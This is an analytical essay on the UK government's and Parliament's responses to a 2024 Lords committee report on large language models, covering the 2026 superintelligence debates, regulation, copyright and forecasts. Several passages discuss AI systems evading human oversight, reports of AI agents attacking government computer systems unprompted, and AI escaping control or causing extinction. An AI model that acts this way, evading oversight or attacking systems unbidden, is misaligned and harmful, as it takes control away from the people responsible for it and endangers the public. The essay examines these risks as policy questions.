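Lord Vallance of Balham, the science minister and a former Government Chief Scientific Adviser, said that experts "hotly debated" the existential threat. He cited Yann LeCun of Meta, who called such fears "preposterously ridiculous", Hinton, who thought it was time to confront them, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who wanted a middle way. Vallance did not say which view he found most convincing. Such disagreement is a poor reason to treat the chance as zero, because someone who thought LeCun nine times as likely as Hinton to be right would still have to act on a tenth of Hinton's estimate.

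Strasburger had asked what the government was doing about the risk that humans would lose control. Vallance pointed to a central AI risk function, a team of policymakers and AI experts that monitors and prepares for AI risks. In the long term, he said, it would have to consider whether "autonomous harm" would emerge, when, and with what effect. That is a reasonable programme of study, but he named no measure the government would take if the team concluded the danger was real.

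Vallance called the voluntary approach to testing "the correct one" because it had persuaded big companies to come to the AI Safety Institute. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had given the Institute privileged access, and that week it had published a detailed report on its pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude model. The committee had called it naïve to rely on such goodwill for long. Vallance's answer was also hard to reconcile with his promise, earlier in the speech, of "binding requirements" for the few companies that develop the most advanced models and a statutory footing for the Institute. He may have meant that the law would build on voluntary testing, but he did not say whether a company could still refuse a test.

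Viscount Camrose, by then speaking for the opposition, thanked Strasburger and Griffiths for "a very good corrective", but he singled out deliberate misuse and did not mention losing control of AI.

### The debates of January 2026

The Lords returned to the subject several times in January 2026, this time focusing on superintelligence. On 8 January Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened a short debate on how to keep advanced AI safe and controllable. He cited a warning by the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". Fairfax asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatened extinction, to prevent its development in the UK and to seek an international ban. Not all speakers agreed with him (Hansard, 2026). Baroness Bennett thought there was much hype about human-level AI and worried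 more about societies that depend on vulnerable power and data networks. Baroness Kidron argued that AI would escape control because people had built systems for which nobody was responsible, not because it had suddenly become clever.

Lord Leong, replying for the government, said the MI5 warning was about responsibility, not panic or science fiction. He said the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) had tested more than 30 advanced models and would distribute up to £15 million for research on keeping AI controllable. He wanted existing regulators to deal with most AI at the point of use. When Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether this gave developers of general AI "a free pass", Leong said the government was still working out at which level to regulate.

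Baroness Harding, who had sat on the committee during its LLM inquiry, wanted a body like the one that Mary Warnock led on human fertilisation in the early 1980s. Warnock's committee proposed a 14-day limit on embryo research when scientists could keep embryos alive for only a couple of days, so it settled the moral question before the technology made it urgent. Harding argued that the Institute studied what models could do, and that ethicists, philosophers and social scientists should help decide what models ought to do. The committee had similarly asked in 2024 for such people to advise the Institute. Harding raised her proposal with the government again on 26 January, during an oral question from Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer. According to Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answered by describing the Institute's existing research.

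Hunt moved the debate on an international moratorium on 29 January. He argued that companies were racing because each feared its competitors, and that no country, including the United States and China, had an interest in losing control of its military systems. He cited the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as precedents and noted that Hassabis had said he would support a pause if everyone else joined it. Five of the ten speakers other than the minister favoured a moratorium or a prohibition (Hansard, 2026). Strasburger, one of the five, gave figures this time, citing reviews that he said put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 5% to 20%. If those figures are right, the insurance argument hardly needs defending against the objection that the risk is small, but he did not name the reviews or say what period they covered.

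The other five had practical doubts or did not want to stop the research. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the Trump administration would probably obstruct it. Lord Tarassenko called it unenforceable and asked for a consultation on requiring companies by law to open their models for testing, which is close to what the committee had recommended in 2024. Lord Markham feared that a one-sided pause would let North Korea or al-Qaeda develop superintelligence first. He said that nuclear weapons have spread even though they need large, visible plants, and that a superintelligence project would be easier to hide.

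Markham's objection depends on how much equipment such a project needs. Lord Goldsmith had argued on 8 January that the most advanced systems rely on scarce chips in massive data centres, which would give governments something to monitor. Hunt's comparison with weapons treaties is fair if that remains true, but if developers learn to do the same work with far less hardware, Markham is right that nobody could check compliance.

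Lloyd said that the government wanted AI to remain "secure and controllable" and described the Institute's testing, its work with other countries and more than £500 million for British AI companies. She argued that the UK would be safest if it was a leader in developing and using the technology. She did not use the words "moratorium" or "superintelligence". Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, took her answer as a dismissal of the proposal. The argument that a country keeps its influence by building AI is very similar to Stowell's in 2024, although it came from a minister of the other party.

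Nobody who spoke on 8, 26 or 29 January cited the committee's report. Clement-Jones mentioned a Lords report on AI, but a different committee had published it eight years earlier. The debates ended without votes, and the speakers were a small part of a House with several hundred members. Not all of them had prepared independently. Fairfax, Hunt and Baroness Foster thanked ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, for its support, and Baroness Ritchie acknowledged its briefings. Some points recur across speeches, such as the remark by Anthropic's chief executive that people understand perhaps 3% of how AI systems work.

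According to Clement-Jones, more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties backed ControlAI's campaign, which also called for licences for advanced AI and proof of safety before deployment. This is evidence of what the group wanted by 2026, but it doesn't show how the group had received the committee's 2024 report. In *A pause on superintelligent AI?*, the blogger lovkush was astonished that the Lords had discussed a moratorium so seriously and complained that the minister had not addressed superintelligence directly. The post did not mention the 2024 report either.

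## The government's replies and what happened afterwards

Four days after the committee's report came out, the government published DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), its response to the consultation on its AI White Paper. Ministers still wanted existing regulators to deal with AI, without a general AI law. But Computer Weekly reported that they had set out "initial thinking" on binding requirements for companies developing the most powerful systems, since voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk". In *UK government sets out approach to AI regulation*, the law firm Cooley mentioned a register of AI risks and expected an update on the new requirements by the end of 2024.

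Much of this was close to what the committee wanted, but officials could hardly have drafted it in reply to a report published four days earlier. The inquiry had been running in public since July 2023 and may have influenced them, though neither side claimed this in the letters that followed.

### The letters of spring 2024

Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, signed the formal reply on 17 April, and the government published it on 2 May. Donelan (2024) conceded little on the balance of the government's strategy. She welcomed the committee's support for the government's "overall approach" and wrote that getting the balance right was already "a key priority". As evidence, she cited more than £3.5 billion of investment in AI over a decade, including £1.5 billion for computing and £100 million for the AI Safety Institute.

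Donelan put off the mandatory tests. She agreed that "some binding measures will ultimately be required", but said they should wait until people understood the risks better. Her examples were transparency and accountability, and she did not mention compulsory tests or powers to suspend a release or recall a model. She readily agreed, however, with the committee's advice that it was too early for primary legislation aimed solely at LLMs.

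The voluntary arrangements were not yet working well either. Computer Weekly's *Lords say government must ‘go beyond’ current approach to LLMs* cited an April 2024 Politico story reporting that the Institute had not managed to carry out extensive tests before release, despite the agreements made at Bletchley.

Donelan did not directly answer the request for warning indicators. She pointed instead to the Institute's planned evaluations and to the AI Risk Register, which the government's central AI risk function was developing. The register was to cover catastrophic and immediate risks and be consistent with the National Security Risk Assessment. A register of what could go wrong and how bad it would be is useful, but the committee wanted to know what warning signs officials would be able to see beforehand.

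The government and the committee largely agreed on open models. Donelan wanted any rules for highly capable models to be "nuanced, targeted" and to spare valuable open-source work, though she gave no date for the security review that the committee wanted done quickly. She was more negative about a sovereign LLM, meaning one that the UK would develop or control for its own use. The committee had asked only for a study of the options, but Donelan replied that such a model was unsuitable and perhaps not feasible "at this stage", partly because the infrastructure would be expensive. She said the government would work on improving open models for its own use.

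In the reply, Donelan was most forthcoming about legal liability, which the committee had wanted the government to review. She wrote that businesses using AI might be "on the hook" for risks that arise when a developer trains the model, and that existing law made it hard to hold developers to account. She had engaged legal experts to look into the problem.

On copyright, Donelan reported that the talks on a voluntary code had failed. She supported more transparency about training data but would not comment on how the law applied while cases were before the courts. The committee had wanted a list of options by spring 2024 if the talks failed, but the reply contained none.

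On the day the reply appeared, Baroness Stowell called the government's record on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating" and its silence "a de facto endorsement of tech firms' practices" (Stowell, 2024). She rejected the excuse about court cases, since ministers can say what they intend the law to be without commenting on lawsuits. She also suspected that a few large publishers would get licensing deals while smaller outlets lost out. She contrasted the government's handling of copyright with its work on safety, where the Institute had received about £400 million and the Prime Minister's attention. On copyright, the government had set up a series of roundtables and then disbanded them.

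Dan Conway of the Publishers Association found the reply "deeply disappointing", according to The Bookseller (2024). He welcomed its support for licensing and transparency but wanted a timetable. He also echoed the committee's complaint that copyright had received less political attention than other areas of AI. After the February consultation response, he had asked for compensation for work that developers had already used.

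Stowell was friendlier about the rest of the reply. She welcomed the work on computing, start-ups and safety tests for high-risk models, but noted that the government had conceived many of the initiatives on Donelan's list before the shift towards safety. She repeated that market competition should be an explicit objective of AI policy. She wanted safeguards against regulatory capture beyond the existing rule that the Institute's researchers declare their interests. She also said the reply had "substantial similarities" to the February consultation response, so the committee had learned little new.

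Donelan (2024) replied on 16 May and promised little more. She said competition was already a core objective of the government's Plan for Digital Regulation, but that plan concerned digital markets in general, and Stowell had asked for something specific to AI. On regulatory capture, Donelan argued that the government now employed its own experts, many with experience at leading AI companies, "without compromising our impartiality". Employing them reduces officials' reliance on outside advice, but people from a few companies could still shape policy, which was part of the committee's concern. Donelan accepted that copyright "may require legal clarification" but set no date for it.

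She also thanked the committee for acknowledging that the February consultation response matched many of its recommendations. But Stowell had compared two government documents with each other, and had not acknowledged any such match.

### Growth and security under Labour

Six days after that letter, Rishi Sunak called the general election that the Conservatives lost in July 2024. The new Labour government's first step, against the committee's wishes, was to shelve £1.3 billion of computing projects in August, including the Edinburgh supercomputer that Donelan had listed in April. It revived the Edinburgh plan in June 2025 with up to £750 million.

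By then policy had turned firmly towards opportunity. In January 2025 the government published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* by Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped to prepare the Bletchley summit, and agreed to act on its 50 recommendations. The plan proposed a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity for AI research by 2030, special zones for data centres and a unit to support British AI companies. The committee had asked for much of this, but the government had been elected on a promise of growth and had its own reasons to want it, so the similarity is not evidence that ministers acted on the report.

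In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This moved the Institute closer to the crimes the committee thought most pressing, but further from bias and discrimination, which the committee had also wanted ministers to take more seriously. The Institute also grew, from 30 technical experts in April 2024, according to Donelan, to more than a hundred in October 2026, according to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*).

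### The law that did not arrive

Labour promised in July 2024 to seek legislation on the most powerful models, and Lord Vallance told the Lords much the same that November. More than two years after Labour's promise, ministers were still discussing whether they needed legislation. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) reported that a government spokesperson said in September 2026 that nobody should assume the existing rules would "always be sufficient".

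At the Labour conference soon afterwards, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the power and data centres to build it and because copyright law made training a frontier LLM illegal. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quoted John Buyers of the law firm CMS, who thought Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer who trains on unlicensed work risks a civil claim from the copyright owners, which is different from a ban. Copyright law also does not stop developers from training a model abroad and then offering it to British users, which is how most frontier models reach the country.

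Narayan sounded more willing on 12 October. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release a system if they could not control its risks. This was only a request, and the committee had wanted the power to stop a release. The accompanying Cabinet Office announcement, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), had more in common with the committee's report. The government would look at how operators could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. It would also consider changing the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services, including from AI systems that evade human oversight. Near-miss reporting is the closest the government has come to an answer on warning indicators, but in October it still had to work out the details with Parliament and technical experts.

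A week later ministers tabled an amendment to the bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described it as a way to learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent a repeat, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. The commentator Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the clause much more broadly, as letting ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require developers to test their models and sanction those that refused. A developer could come under the law if, for example, an energy company used its model.

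If Smith is right, the clause is the closest any government has come to the mandatory tests the committee proposed. Because it would work through cyber security law, its application would depend more on who uses a model than on how dangerous the model is.

That reading is hard to reconcile with what the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said on 6 December. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reported that he rejected a legal duty to test frontier models before release because Britain might lose access to them. The head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had recently called for such testing to become the norm. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, also reported Reynolds as saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law.

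Smith cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the European Union, which has a dedicated AI law. These figures are only a rough guide to how much access Britain would lose by passing its own law, because the two markets differ in many other ways and a tougher British law might provoke a stronger reaction. But the gap of four percentage points is modest, and the 7% arose without any such law in Britain.

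Reynolds's argument also supports the committee's 2024 warning that Britain could become strategically dependent on overseas technology firms. Smith wrote in October 2026 that Britain still had no general-purpose model developer of its own. By December 2026 a minister was giving dependence on foreign models as the reason not to regulate them.

### Copyright after 2024

The government set out its options on copyright in a consultation in December 2024, some months after the committee's deadline. It preferred to let developers train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. Most of the 11,520 responses were against this. During the consultation, the dispute also became part of Parliament's debate on a data bill, and the resulting Act required ministers to report back.

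The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 18 March 2026, said that ministers no longer preferred the opt-out and would not reform the law until they were confident that the change would work for both industries. Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* noted that sources close to Kyle had signalled the retreat in May 2025. The government agreed that rights holders needed to know more about training data, but proposed to develop best practice with industry instead of making disclosure compulsory. It would not intervene in the licensing market for now.

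The committee had not taken sides on the opt-out in 2024, but in March 2026 its separate report on AI and the creative industries backed a licensing-first approach, mandatory transparency and no commercial exception for data mining, as HSF Kramer's *UK government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed* noted. The government promised to consider that inquiry's findings carefully, and SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026) recorded its formal answer in May. This shows that the government paid attention to the later report, but not whether the 2024 report influenced it. The number of hostile responses better explains the retreat on the opt-out.

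The committee's warning against waiting for the courts has held up well. Breese recounts that Getty Images dropped its claim about training against Stability AI because it accepted there was no evidence that the training took place in the UK. The case that came closest to testing the question therefore left it open. The committee had also asked in 2024 for a plain statement of what the law was. Narayan was the minister who eventually gave one, in the disputed remark about superintelligence.

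### The forecasts as their three years run out

Most of the committee's predictions covered the period up to early 2027. It expected LLMs at first to make existing crimes easier and cheaper, and the evidence on cybercrime mostly supports this. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* reported in November 2026 that the National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

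One development fits the committee's forecast less well. Breese refers to reports that AI agents made by American laboratories, acting in unpredictable ways, had attacked the computer systems of government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. The near-term security risks the committee described involved people misusing a tool. When an agent attacks a government website without anyone intending it, it is not obvious who could be prosecuted under existing criminal law.

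Open models still trail closed ones, as the committee expected, but only by some months. The lag gives defenders a little time, but not much, since the attackers the agency described were already using cheap open models among other tools.

The committee also found no plausible evidence of imminent mass unemployment. That appears to have been right, though a forecast about "imminent" job losses is little guide to the 2030s. In his October speech Narayan spoke of people's anxiety about their jobs and promised that working people would not bear the burden of the change. He presented this as a fear about the future, which is consistent with the committee's finding, but confirming it would take employment figures.

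AI is now clearly helping to build AI. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions the previous month. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in November 2026 that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). People still direct and review much of the work, so AI is not yet improving itself without human involvement, the prospect that worries some researchers most.

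METR's work is also relevant to long-term planning, which Stuart Russell told the committee in 2023 was the biggest piece missing from AI. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A model that completes more than three working days' worth of software engineering must be able to follow some kind of plan.

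This does not show that Russell's missing piece is now in place. He was talking about planning in the physical world, whereas most of METR's tasks are software, and METR's measure requires a model to succeed only half the time. But the committee's confidence about the next ten years rested partly on what LLMs could not do, and in this respect they have changed a great deal in three years. The five-year estimate that Russell passed on from some colleagues runs to September 2028, counted from when he gave evidence.

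The committee forecast that an existential disaster was "almost certain" not to happen within three years, and so far nothing it would have classed as one has happened. This does not show that concern about existential risk was exaggerated, because most people who were concerned did not expect a disaster by 2027 either. Jacob Coxon, for example, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone, spoke of the end of the decade.

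Three years without an existential disaster are weak evidence about whose forecast of the risk is right. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that one forecaster puts the chance of such a disaster in that period at 1 in 100, another puts it at 1 in a million, and a reader at first finds them equally credible. Both expect the period to pass without a disaster, so when it does, the reader's confidence in the more worried forecaster should fall only from 50% to about 49.7%. If that forecaster had thought the danger would begin only in the 2030s, the reader's confidence should not fall at all. And if the disaster were extinction, nobody would be left to record that the reassuring forecast had been wrong.

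Smaller and more frequent events are much more informative. If AI systems escaped their operators' control ten times in one year and a hundred times in the next, with similar levels of use and reporting, there would be more reason to worry even if every case was harmless, and there would be less if the number fell while the systems became more capable. Britain had no settled way of collecting such reports when the Cabinet Office announced its work on near misses. The committee had asked for warning signs as an immediate priority two years and eight months earlier.
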